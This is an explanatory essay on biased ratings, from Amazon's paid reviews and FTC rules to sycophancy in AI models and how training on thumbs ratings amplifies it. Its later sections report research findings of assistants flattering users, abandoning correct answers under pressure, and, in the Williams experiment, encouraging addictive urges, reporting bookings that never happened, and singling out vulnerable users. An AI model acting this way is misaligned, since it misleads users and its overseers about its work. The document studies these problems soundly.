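Star ratings fell in the 2022 version but did not change in the latest one. The 2022 version built a comparison group from a weighted mix of unaffected products, while the later versions matched each affected product with similar ones and used difference-in-differences. Because several results reversed when the method changed, the findings about length, images and tone deserve less confidence than the increase in the number of reviews, which appears in all three versions.

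The 5% increase in organic reviews is modest. In the 2022 sample, the affected products received about two reviews in a week when they received any, so 5% would be at most one extra review every ten weeks. Any increase is still notable, because Park, Shin and Xie found that such products sold less well after the ban. If both findings hold for the same products, a larger share of their buyers must have been writing reviews.

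Park, Wu and colleagues considered two ways paid reviews might affect organic ones. They might discourage buyers from writing a review by making the product seem to have enough already, or encourage buyers who notice the disclaimers, distrust the paid reviews and feel that an honest one is still needed. The increase in organic reviews after the ban supports the first explanation, and the effect was strongest when readers gave reviews little attention. This explanation also fits the sales results, since in both cases people seem to have taken labelled reviews largely at face value.

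Removing the biased reviews therefore seems to have led to fewer disappointed buyers and slightly more organic reviews. A developer who removes paid ratings is more likely to see the first benefit than the second, because a paid thumbs-up is private and can't make other users feel that their own ratings are unnecessary.

Amazon could also remove these reviews easily because the reviewers had disclosed the incentive. A developer can do the same with ratings that it paid for, but nothing marks a thumbs-up that a user gave out of politeness. Deleting a rating from a dataset also doesn't change a model already trained on it, whereas deleting a review changes the product page at once.

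### Fake reviews in private groups

Some sellers and experts said that the ban had merely pushed an open trade underground. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2021) reports that sellers advertised in private Facebook groups for people who would buy a product and give it five stars. Once the review appeared, the seller refunded the price through PayPal. For about 15% of products, the seller also paid a commission, which averaged $6.24.

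On a typical day in 2020, He and colleagues found about 23 active Facebook groups trading in reviews. The groups had an average of 16,000 members, though many people belonged to several. Each group received more than 500 requests for reviews a day. Facebook deleted groups from time to time, but new ones soon replaced them.

Sellers tried to make the reviews look organic. They gave reviewers search terms instead of a link to the product, asked them to wait about ten days before posting, and encouraged long reviews with photos. Because the reviewer had bought the product, the review carried a "verified purchase" tag. Unlike with the incentivized reviews Amazon used to allow, the reviewer had to give five stars to get the money and didn't disclose receiving it.

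Research assistants identified about 1,500 products whose sellers were recruiting reviewers this way, and He and colleagues tracked them on Amazon. The weekly number of reviews roughly doubled and ratings rose, but ratings returned to their old level within two to four weeks. Sales stayed higher for longer, then fell after the seller stopped recruiting. Amazon eventually deleted about half of these products' reviews, but it took more than 100 days on average, and by then the seller had already benefited.

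Sellers might also have been advertising or cutting prices during these campaigns, so higher sales alone don't prove that the reviews worked. To isolate the effect of the reviews, Sherry He and colleagues used a short period when Amazon deleted reviews in bulk. Products whose sellers had recruited reviewers just before the deletions didn't get the usual boost in ratings, but were otherwise similar to products that did. Comparing the two groups showed that fake reviews increased sales.

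After the fake review campaigns ended, the share of one-star reviews rose, especially for new products, and these reviews focused on poor quality. Sherry He and colleagues conclude that mostly low-quality products used fake reviews and that buyers felt deceived. On Taobao, by contrast, better sellers were more likely to offer rebates, probably because they had to pay for negative reviews as well as positive ones. Sellers in the Facebook groups paid only for five-star reviews, so a bad product cost no more to promote than a good one.

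This evidence does not show that the ban caused the hidden market. He and colleagues collected their data more than three years after the ban and had no earlier figures to compare. Some manipulation came before the ban, since Amazon said when announcing it that it had suspended, banned or sued thousands of people for manipulating reviews over the previous year. Some sellers who lost a legal way to buy reviews may well have turned to an illegal one, but nobody has measured how many. Park, Wu and colleagues found that sellers switching to undisclosed rewards after the ban did not explain the rise in organic reviews.

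The practice has continued. In a July 2023 survey, 10% of people in Great Britain who had bought from Amazon in the past year had found a card in a parcel offering a reward for a five-star review, according to Which?'s *One in 10 Amazon customers offered 'bribes' for positive reviews*. Amazon says three brokers it forced to stop had nearly 350,000 people willing to write fake reviews. *Misinformation and Mistrust*, a later study of the same market, estimates that fake reviews harm shoppers mainly by leading them to worse products, and less by making them distrust reviews in general.

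### The American rule on reviews

US law now covers part of what Amazon banned. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer-protection agency, has a Consumer Review Rule that took effect on 21 October 2024, according to KJK's *FTC Consumer Review Rule Enforcement* (2026). Among other practices, the rule bans fake reviews, undisclosed reviews by company insiders and suppressing negative reviews. Each violation can cost up to $53,088, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Issues Warning Letters for Violations of Consumer Reviews Rule*.

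The rule also bans rewards that depend on whether a review is positive or negative. Mondaq's *FTC Signals Heightened Enforcement of New Consumer Review Rule* notes that this applies even if the condition is only implied. A card that promises a refund for five stars breaks the rule, but a free blender in return for an honest review generally doesn't. The rule is therefore narrower than Amazon's ban. For honest incentivized reviews, the FTC has recommended clear disclosure, which Amazon already required before 2016. Park, Shin and Xie found that ratings in reviews with this disclosure were still inflated by half a star.

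According to DLA Piper (2025), the FTC had alleged a violation of the rule in only one case by the end of 2025, against Growth Cave. On 22 December 2025, it sent warning letters to ten unnamed companies. Around the same time, it withdrew an order that had barred Rytr, an AI writing tool, from generating reviews. Mondaq reports that the agency decided its complaint had not shown a violation of the law and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation.

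In 2026 the FTC also announced a proposed settlement with the makers of TruHeight, a supplement they claimed would make children taller. According to the National Law Review, the complaint accused the company of rewarding customers for five-star reviews and having employees post fake ones. Inside Privacy's *FTC and DOJ Continue Focus on Consumer Reviews Rule* reports that on 11 May the Justice Department and Illinois sued Premium Home Service, a supposed home-repair business that employed no technicians, and asked for civil penalties under the rule.

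Reviews also featured in broader FTC cases that autumn. Newsroom America (2026) reported that in October a court halted the business of Digital Forensics Corporation, which the agency accused of using deceptive reviews to sell help to sextortion victims. The outlet also reported that in November the clothing retailer SHEIN agreed to pay $100 million to settle claims, including one that it had suppressed negative reviews.

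These cases all involve reviews that companies used to persuade customers, and private thumbs ratings aren't used that way. The rule might matter if a company paid for thumbs-up ratings and then advertised its approval rate, but it probably does little to stop a developer from biasing ratings and then training a model on them.

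## Why users reward agreement and flattery

A seller on Amazon had to give away a product or refund its price to influence a rating. An AI assistant can please users for free by telling them that they are right or that their work is excellent. Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests. If people respond to sycophancy as they respond to a gift, thumbs ratings could be too high for the same reason that paid reviews are.

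### Flattery as payment

The argument has three premises:

1. A reward from whoever is being rated raises the rating.
2. Praise and agreement are rewards.
3. An assistant can give these rewards inside the answer that the user is rating.

If all three hold, flattery can inflate thumbs ratings without any coupon or cash.

Research on paid reviews supports the first premise, although a seller's reward sometimes had only a tiny effect. It is unclear whether the premise applies to software, since presumably few users feel indebted to a chatbot.

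However, flattery can raise ratings without making users grateful. A user who is told their business plan is brilliant may sincerely conclude that the assistant has good judgement. The argument can therefore hold without the first premise, as long as people rate agreeable answers more highly.

### How people rate agreement

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments that tested this. In the first, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute, playing someone Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. They then read an AI answer that either defended or faulted their behaviour. In the second, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that sided either with or against them.

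In both experiments, people rated the quality of the approving answers 9% higher, were 13% more willing to use the model again, and trusted it 6% to 9% more. They also became more convinced that they had been right and less willing to apologise or make amends.

The main limitation is that the live experiment compared the approving chatbot with one instructed to treat the user's behaviour as unjustified and morally unacceptable. The result therefore shows that people prefer approval to blame, but not whether they prefer approval to a neutral answer.

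In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared four versions of one OpenAI model, made by changing its instructions. One put accuracy ahead of agreement, one had no special instructions, and two were flattering to different degrees. Two hundred people each used one version to discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day week should be standard. In a separate test, a simulated user repeatedly pressed each version to accept a wrong answer.

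| Version | Correct answers after pressure | Respect, compared with accuracy-first | Satisfaction, compared with accuracy-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy-first | 81.9% | – | – |
| Default | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Mildly flattering | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Strongly flattering | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

The last two columns are in points on a five-point scale. People liked the accuracy-first version least, but the flattering versions did no better than the default, possibly because the default was already agreeable. On three sets of opinion questions with two possible answers, the default sided with the user 72% to 80% of the time, while a neutral model would do so about half the time.

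The accuracy-first version had instructions to stay respectful, but people found it less respectful than the others. Naveed and Fain can't tell whether people disliked the disagreement itself or how the model expressed it. The policy questions also had no correct answers, so no one knowingly chose a less accurate assistant.

Two other experiments help separate a liking for flattery from a dislike of criticism, but their results differ. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) compared answers ranging from critical to extremely flattering. Quality ratings rose from critical answers to neutral or affirming ones, then fell once the answers became sycophantic. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) had 500 people talk briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot and choose one to continue with.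 They chose the sycophantic one 54.6% of the time, well above the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice.

The second premise therefore needs a small correction. Contradicting users reliably reduces their approval of an assistant, but flattering them beyond ordinary agreement sometimes raises it and sometimes lowers it. Either effect is enough to distort ratings. If two answers are equally good but one tells the user something unwelcome, that one will probably get fewer thumbs-up.

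These experiments may also help explain why people rate agreement highly. In the study by Cheng and colleagues, participants described the approving chatbot as objective or fair about as often as others described the critical one that way. That looks more like an honest misjudgement than a returned favour. But people can recognise flattery when asked about it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated highly sycophantic chatbots more than two standard deviations higher on sycophancy than restrained ones. Perhaps few users consider whether a chatbot is flattering them before they click thumbs up or down.

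### How often assistants agree

The third premise is the easiest to confirm. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), the version of the Cheng study published in *Science*, compared 11 models with people who had answered similar requests for advice. The models endorsed what the user had done or planned to do 49% more often than the people did. In 2,000 Reddit disputes where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average.

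Researchers had noticed the problem several years earlier. In 2023, a team led by Mrinank Sharma published *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. According to Naveed and Fain, the paper found that models would abandon correct answers when users challenged them and gave kinder feedback on work that users said was their own. It also found that the human comparisons used to train assistants can favour answers that agree with the user, even when those answers are no more truthful.

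Naveed and Fain repeated the feedback test on their 2026 model. They asked for comments on arguments, mathematical work and poems, with and without a remark giving the user's opinion of the work. When the user said "I really like" the work, the default version's feedback became more positive in 95% of the cases where it changed. When the user said they disliked the same work, it became more positive in only 2%. The accuracy-first version's feedback also shifted toward the user's opinion, but less often (65% and 7%).

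The rate of sycophancy depends heavily on the topic. Anthropic found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of the conversations in which people asked Claude for guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships. It then trained newer models on made-up relationship conversations that resembled the ones where Claude had been most likely to give in. In relationship guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 had half the rate of Opus 4.6. Assistants can flatter users inside the answer, but developers have some control over how much they do so.

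### What Claude's thumbs ratings show

Researchers pay people in experiments to fill in questionnaires. The best evidence about how people rate answers in ordinary use comes from Anthropic's study of Claude, led by Sharma. The team used a Claude model to sort 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 by whether Claude's answers risked distorting what users believed, how they judged right and wrong, or what they did.

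A conversation posed a severe risk to a user's beliefs if, for example, Claude confirmed their delusion that the government was plotting against them. Severe risk to beliefs was the most common severe problem, but it appeared in only 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Conversations put users' value judgements at risk when users relied on Claude to tell them whether they or their partners were good people. They put users' actions at risk when users let Claude make personal decisions for them or write intimate messages that they sent unchanged.

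To see how users rated such conversations, Sharma and colleagues sorted 563,612 rated conversations from October 2024 to November 2025 in the same way. Users gave a thumbs-up to 79.8% of them overall. For each of the three kinds of risk, conversations with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than average.

This is what we would expect if users reward flattery, but it doesn't test that directly. Claude risked distorting users' beliefs most often through flattery, but it risked distorting their actions mostly by writing complete scripts and making decisions for them. Someone who asks for a breakup message and gets one may click thumbs-up because it saved them trouble. We also don't know from the study how the same users would have rated a more cautious answer.

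Anthropic acknowledges that selection bias may also distort the ratings. Clicking a thumb shares the conversation with the company, so someone embarrassed by a personal conversation might not rate it. This would remove some of the ratings most likely to be negative.

Timing could also explain part of the gap. The share of thumbs-up rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% a year later, and risky conversations became more common over the same period. Suppose that users rated risky and ordinary conversations alike, but that between two equally large periods, overall approval rose from 75% to 83% and the risky share of ratings rose from 2% to 6%. Across both periods, risky conversations would have 81% approval and all conversations 79%, a two-point gap due only to timing. Comparing conversations from the same month would remove this effect. Differences between topics are a smaller concern, because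 Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern in every topic.

Sharma and colleagues also checked whether a reward model would favour risky answers. They had Claude write 3,600 conversations that invited such answers and kept the 360 most likely to produce them. For each conversation, they generated 32 answers and labelled the risky ones. They then drew N of these at random from the full set of 32 and kept the one that the reward model scored highest, a method called best-of-N sampling.

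If 40% of the answers are risky and risk doesn't affect the reward model's scores, about 40% of the winners will be risky whatever N is. If the model always scores risky answers above safe ones, 87% of the winners will be risky when N is 4 (1 − 0.6⁴). In the test, the share of risky winners barely changed as N grew, so the reward model didn't clearly score risky answers higher or lower than safe ones.

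That is milder than the thumbs ratings would suggest. But Anthropic had trained this reward model to give higher scores to helpful, honest and harmless answers, so the test doesn't show how a model trained only on thumbs ratings would score them. The labels were also inconsistent, which could hide a small preference.

### Is a pleased user a bribed one?

A good objection to all of this is that an assistant's manner is part of the service, just as a waiter's kindness is part of a good meal. A user who wanted encouragement and got it has a legitimate reason to click thumbs-up, and calling that rating inflated would be condescending.

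A second experiment by Naveed and Fain gives the objection some support. Another 198 people each wrote two emails, one to a shop and one to a property manager, and revised them using feedback from one of the four versions of the model. After adjusting for the quality of the first drafts, the average final scores differed by less than 0.05 points on a five-point scale. If flattery doesn't make the work worse, users benefit from the pleasure it gives them. However, the emails may have been too easy to reveal a difference.

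We can separate good service from inflation by asking whether the user would still approve after learning the relevant facts or living with the result. If they would, their pleasure was part of the service; otherwise, the rating was too high.

Suppose someone shows an assistant a plan to open a café. Rent is $9,000 a month, and they expect to sell 2,000 cups of coffee a month at a profit of $3 each. The assistant praises the idea and gets a thumbs-up. But the café would lose $3,000 a month before paying any staff, and an owner who realised this would probably withdraw the thumbs-up. A friendly answer that pointed out the loss would keep its thumbs-up. The outcome alone can mislead, because if the plan were sound and a flood closed the café, the owner might wrongly blame good advice.

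Suppose someone describes a mole that has changed shape, and the assistant says not to worry. If most such moles are harmless, most people who get this answer will stay happy with it. But they might change their minds if they learned that a doctor should examine a changing mole. Here the facts are a better guide to the quality of the answer than the outcome is, because careless reassurance usually turns out fine.

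Agreement isn't always comforting. Anthropic gives the example of a user with some common symptoms who fears they have a rare disease. Confirming the fear without caveats would be sycophantic, but it would also be frightening, so the user might not give the response a thumbs-up.

Suppose a user leaves a friend out of a trip and asks an assistant whether the friend is overreacting. The assistant replies that the user did nothing wrong, though it hasn't heard the friend's side. If the user later heard that side, they would probably still be glad the assistant had sympathized with them about a painful situation, but they might not be glad it had sided against the friend. Reasonable people could also hear both sides and still disagree, so there may be no single correct rating.

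A quarrel with a friend is the hardest case to test because the answer can affect whether the user learns the facts. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, approving answers were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view, and they left people less inclined to make amends. A user who therefore never contacts the friend has little reason to change the rating.

### Do ratings fall once users know more?

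Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran the closest experiment to this test, reported in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*. They had 2,610 people talk to a sycophantic chatbot about a real conflict. One group saw a banner throughout the conversation warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. Another group's banner added that such agreement had been shown to harm relationships and well-being.

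The warnings reduced trust in the chatbot and willingness to use it again, but only by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. The longer warning also reduced quality ratings by 0.14 standard deviations. People who saw a warning felt about as well understood as those who didn't, and were about as convinced that they had been right.

This could mean that people knew about the flattery and liked the answers anyway, as the objection predicts. But the banner only described a tendency, like telling the café owner that advisers sometimes flatter their clients without mentioning the missing $3,000. Ibrahim and colleagues also suggest that people may believe such a warning but assume it applies to others. A stronger test would show users a specific error in the answer and then ask them to rate the answer again.

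Some users notice the flattery themselves. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) analysed users' discussions of ChatGPT. Some who realised that their confidence rested on flattery lost motivation and began to doubt their work. Others valued the validation as emotional support. By the test above, the first group's earlier approval was inflated, while the second group's may not have been, even if both groups received similar answers.

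The Claude ratings give some evidence of how people rate advice after living with the result. When users had acted on Claude's advice and regretted it, the share of thumbs-up ratings was below average. This is partly true by definition, because Sharma and colleagues counted an action as distorted only if the user expressed regret or a similar sense that it had not been their own choice, and such users were unlikely to be satisfied.

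Users who had adopted false beliefs and appeared to act on them, for instance by ending a relationship, still gave above-average ratings. Most showed no regret, presumably because they still believed what Claude had confirmed. Asking users for ratings later would therefore miss some of the most serious cases, because living with the result exposes a bad answer only if the user comes to see it as bad.

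### Friendliness, politeness and other pressures

A friendly tone could raise ratings even when the assistant doesn't agree with the user. Cheng and colleagues tested this in their first experiment by writing each answer in both a machine-like style and the style of a close friend. Approving answers raised people's willingness to use the model again by 0.83 points on a seven-point scale in the machine-like style, compared with about 0.26 points in the friendly style, calculated from the published coefficients. Approving answers also raised trust in the model's honesty and goodwill by 0.61 points in the machine-like style, but had almost no effect on it in the friendly style.

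Warmth and agreement may therefore partly substitute for each other. If so, an assistant that criticises users could regain some of the approval it loses by phrasing the criticism more kindly. This would also fit the low respect ratings for the accuracy-first model. The evidence is modest, since the difference in willingness to return was barely statistically significant and tone did not change how right people thought they were.

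Other research on warmth is mixed, so we can't say that warmth always raises ratings. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites one study in which warmth did not make people more accepting of a chatbot, and another in which people trusted an extroverted AI financial adviser more even though its guidance was worse. The second result is more worrying for ratings because it suggests that personality can hide a difference in quality.

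Flattery seems to work even when people think an AI wrote the answer. In the additional experiment that Cheng and colleagues reported in *Science*, 801 people read answers that supposedly came from either a human or an AI. Approving answers influenced people's judgement of the dispute about equally in both cases, and people preferred them in both cases.

Politeness may also lead users to reward agreement and flattery, but the evidence for this is weaker. Users may not want to end a pleasant conversation with a thumbs-down, and users of Meta AI often add a heart as a friendly goodbye. But the rating is private and the assistant doesn't react to it, so users have little to gain from being polite. None of the experiments above separates politeness from a sincere belief that the friendlier answer was better. Researchers could do so by having people rate the same answer either to the assistant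 itself or on an unrelated form. If the ratings given to the assistant were higher, politeness would be a likely explanation.

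## What goes wrong when a biased rating becomes a training target

Inflated ratings on a shopping site lead some people to buy the wrong product, but when they are used in training, they change how the assistant answers from then on, so even a small bias in the ratings can grow into a large change in behaviour.

### Shoppers and training algorithms

A shopper who sees an average of 4.9 stars can read the reviews, notice the disclaimers and trust the average a little less, though sales after Amazon's ban suggest that many shoppers don't. A training algorithm receives only the score, so unless the developer builds in a correction, a point earned by flattery counts as much as one earned by accuracy.

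Shoppers also choose among products that already exist, and picking the top-rated blender out of 100 doesn't make any blender worse. They may still be disappointed, because the top-rated product is more likely than most to have a rating that is too high. This is called the winner's curse. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) shows that it can occur even when a model's predictions are accurate on past data. Choosing the option with the best prediction can lead to cases unlike those in the data, where the model is less reliable.

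Training on biased ratings compounds the bias. The algorithm makes highly rated answers more likely, so the next batch contains more of whatever earned the high ratings, and the algorithm then favors the highest-rated answers in that batch. Sellers also respond to ratings, by improving their products or buying fake reviews, but developing a new product takes time and money, while a model can write thousands of new answers quickly and at little cost.

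### The best of 100 answers

A simple model shows how selection turns a harmless-looking bias into a harmful one. Each answer has a quality q and an amount of flattery f, and users rate it as follows:

rating = q + 0.5f

q and f each follow a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They are independent, so flattering answers are no better or worse on average than blunt ones. Because flattery averages zero, a developer who looked only at the average rating would find no inflation.

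Now take the best-rated of 100 answers. The variance of the rating is 1 + 0.5² = 1.25, so its standard deviation is about 1.118. The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.51, which makes the winning rating about 2.51 × 1.118 = 2.80. For normal variables, the expected quality and flattery behind a given rating are:

expected q = rating × Cov(q, rating) / Var(rating) = rating × 1 / 1.25

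expected f = rating × Cov(f, rating) / Var(rating) = rating × 0.5 / 1.25

The winner therefore has an expected quality q of about 2.24 and an expected flattery f of about 1.12. It is much better than a typical answer, but also more flattering than about 87% of answers.

Whether this is a good trade depends on how much harm flattery does. If an answer's real value to the user is q − cf, where c is the harm per unit of flattery, the winner's expected value is 2.24 − 1.12c, which is negative when c exceeds 2.

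| Answers compared | Quality of winner | Flattery of winner | Value if c = 1 | Value if c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.46 | 0.46 | −0.46 |
| 100 | 2.24 | 1.12 | 1.12 | −1.12 |
| 10,000 | 3.44 | 1.72 | 1.72 | −1.72 |

The last two columns have the same ratings, so a developer who watched only the ratings would see steady progress in either case. When c is 1, selection still helps, but it misses most of the possible gain. Choosing the answer with the highest real value out of 100 would give about 3.55 instead of 1.12.

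If c is above 2, a unit of flattery does more than twice as much harm as a unit of quality does good. That seems unlikely when someone asks for a birthday poem, but quite possible when someone asks whether the government is plotting against them.

Real training also repeats the selection. If each round raised the average answer to the level of the best of four and left the variation unchanged, ten rounds would raise average flattery to 4.6, a level that only about one in half a million of the original answers reached. The usual penalty for drifting from the earlier model would slow this, but the example shows how training can produce answers that were very rare when users gave their first ratings.

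### Random error, rare answers and heavy tails

Some of the assumptions matter little. Random error in the ratings reduces the gains from selection in both quality and flattery by the same proportion, so the threshold stays at 2.

Some evidence also supports treating training as a choice among normally distributed answers. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) replaced human raters with a large reward model so that they knew the "true" score of every answer. They trained smaller reward models on up to 300,000 of the large model's comparisons, then used the smaller models to select answers. The gain in true score was close to what one would expect from picking the best of many normal draws with imperfect information.

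In their formula, the gain grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so doubling the gain would mean raising that number to roughly the fourth power, for example from 100 to 100 million. The extra data would still not remove a preference for flattery that the raters share.

However, the simple model doesn't reproduce a common pattern in which training first makes answers better and then makes them worse. In the table above, value either keeps rising or keeps falling. Aouad and colleagues credit Gao and colleagues (2023) with establishing the pattern in experiments.

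A rare answer that exploits the rating can produce the reversal. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers to one prompt:

| Answer | How often the model gives it | True acceptability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Mediocre | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Exploit | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The reward looks sensible because it ranks the two common answers correctly. Random answers have an average acceptability of 0.74, and picking the highest-reward answer out of four raises the average to 0.84, since that is usually the good answer. But among 100 answers, the exploit appears at least once 87% of the time and is always picked when it does, so the average falls to 0.47. A developer who tested the reward only on small sets of answers would have concluded that it worked well.

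The same thing can happen when errors in the rating have heavier tails than a normal distribution, meaning that extreme values are much more common. If heights had heavy tails, a village might contain someone 20 metres tall. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) considers ratings that equal true value plus an independent error. If the errors have light tails, a very high rating usually reflects both high value and an error that raised the rating, so selecting harder for high ratings keeps improving the answers. But an extreme rating is almost always due to an extreme error when the errors have heavy tails, so the selected answers end up no better than average, however high they score. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that if the errors follow a power law, a heavy-tailed distribution, the rating and the true goal can even become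 negatively correlated.

For flattery, a heavy tail would mean that a few answers please users far more than anything in the normal model would. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found that the scores mostly looked light-tailed, which is reassuring. But their favourable result requires a reward model's errors to be independent of true value, and they think this is probably not the case in real reward models. They also did not test models trained on thumbs ratings.

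### Training on simulated users

Williams and colleagues provided an early test of what repeated training on user feedback does to an actual assistant. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely, and put it in four settings:

- **Therapy:** users described a problem, such as gambling or drinking.
- **Booking:** users asked for a flight, hotel, restaurant or event, but the booking tool returned an error that they couldn't see.
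- **Advice:** users were unsure whether to do something risky, such as stop taking their medication.
- **Politics:** users asked questions that revealed their opinions.

Another language model played the users and scored the answers from 1 to 10. In each round, the best-scoring sixteenth of conversations served as thumbs-up examples and the worst-scoring sixteenth as thumbs-down examples. The researchers trained the assistant on these using KTO, had it hold new conversations, and repeated the process until the scores stopped rising. This selection is strong enough that, in the worked model above, the top sixteenth of answers would average 1.76 in quality and 0.88 in flattery.

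Harmful behaviour emerged within a few rounds. In the therapy setting, the assistant encouraged users to give in to the urges they described. In the booking setting, it reported successful bookings that had never happened, or tried to talk users out of the trip. The assistant also left out risks when giving advice and agreed with extreme political views. Larger models from Google's Gemma 2 family, with up to 27 billion parameters, developed similar problems.

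At first, all the simulated users rewarded such behaviour. This is unrealistic for therapy, where many people would value a hard truth, so Williams and colleagues repeated the experiment with a mixed population. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful validation, the assistant learned to recognize them from their background and gave harmful answers only to them. Nothing in the ratings discouraged this, because the assistant could please the 2% without displeasing anyone else.

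Overall ratings would barely show such a change. If approval among the 2% rose from 20% to 90% and nobody else's changed, overall approval would rise by 1.4 points, which would look like a modest improvement. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity also often failed to detect the problem. The safeguards that Williams and colleagues tried helped only partly, and some made the remaining manipulation subtler.

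A weakness of the study is that all the ratings came from simulated users, whose instructions the researchers wrote. Some of the settings were also contrived. For instance, the booking tool always failed, and users who took the risky action had a good experience afterwards. Williams and colleagues accept that parts of the setup are unrealistic, but say they wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge, not to estimate how often it does. They add that the 2% result requires only a small minority of real users to rate this way. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues, in which training on feedback taught models to mislead human evaluators about factual and coding questions.

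This reply is reasonable, but the experiment also scored every simulated conversation, while real users rate well under 1% of answers. At a rating rate of 0.5%, the vulnerable 2% would leave only about 100 ratings in a million conversations. That may be too few for a model to learn to single them out, although a large product would collect that many quickly.

### When training increases sycophancy

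Training doesn't have to make an assistant more flattering, even if users like flattery. The worked model assumed that flattery and quality were independent. If their correlation is ρ instead, the covariance between flattery and the rating is:

Cov(f, rating) = 0.5 + ρ

When ρ is below −0.5, this is negative, so the best-rated answers are less flattering than average. Users would still enjoy the flattery, but flattering answers would tend to be so much worse in other ways that they would get lower ratings overall.

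Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general version of this result. They study ideal training that maximizes reward minus a penalty for drifting from the original model. Such training changes the probability of each answer as follows:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

The constant β measures how strongly the training favours high rewards. A behaviour becomes more common exactly when it covaries positively with the last factor across the original model's answers.

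Given a prompt in which the user states a false belief, a model might agree 20% of the time and correct the user otherwise. If every agreeing answer earns one point more reward than every correction, training with β = 1 raises the rate of agreement to 40%, and β = 2 raises it to 65%. If agreement earns one point less, training with β = 1 lowers the rate to 8%. If the model never agreed before training, the rate stays at zero.

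When training is weak, only the average rewards for agreeing and correcting matter. As training gets stronger, the highest-scoring answers count for more, so a few very persuasive flattering answers could increase sycophancy even if agreeing scored worse on average than correcting.

Shapira and colleagues tested which case is more common, using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on about 30% to 40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the rest, as the theory predicts.

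These reward models therefore favoured the truth on most questions. But an average over all questions would hide the minority on which training makes answers worse, and that minority may be larger with thumbs ratings. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that bias is greatest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. A rater who shares the user's misconception will prefer an answer that confirms it, and the user is the rater most likely to hold it. Contractors often rate answers to other people's questions, whereas thumbs ratings almost always come from the person who asked.

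### How much raters favour agreement

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, looked for this bias in three public collections of human comparisons. They used a language model to judge how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. They then took the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable answer and subtracted the share in which people preferred the less agreeable one.

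| Collection | Who compared the answers | All claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers acting as users | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors who wrote their own prompts | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators from five countries | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

User ratings favor agreement only weakly overall, and the preference is often strongest when agreement is appropriate, such as when the user has the facts right. But if the training data contains many correct claims, a model could learn that agreement is rewarded even when the user is wrong.

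The last column is more worrying for thumbs ratings. Arena visitors are the raters most like ordinary users, and they strongly preferred answers that agreed with invalid claims about morals and relationships. The conjecture about people rating answers to their own prompts would predict this. But the three collections also differ in their prompts, models and instructions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of who wrote the prompt.

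In a separate experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether training amplifies a slight bias in the scoring. They trained a small Llama model on scores from an AI judge whose instructions either emphasized or suppressed a value such as supportiveness or social harmony. After 10 training steps, models trained to show a value agreed inappropriately 0.3 percentage points more often than models trained to suppress it. After 1,000 steps the gap had grown to 3 points, which is still fairly small, and it was positive for all 20 values tested. The researchers had chosen those values because they were likely to encourage agreement. When they used 20 random values instead, they found gaps in both directions.

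### Sycophancy before and after preference training

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training on people's preferences makes models much more sycophantic, as it should if those preferences are the main cause of sycophancy. It compared copies of three small open models that their developers had released after each stage of training. Before any preference training, when the models had only learned to imitate example answers, they already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they would show after it. Preference training raised the sycophancy score in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points, and lowered it or left it unchanged in the other five.

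This is good evidence that preference training doesn't cause all sycophancy. But many of the example answers came from more advanced models that had already been through preference training, so the new models may have picked up some of its effects from those answers. Yang and colleagues acknowledge they can't rule this out.

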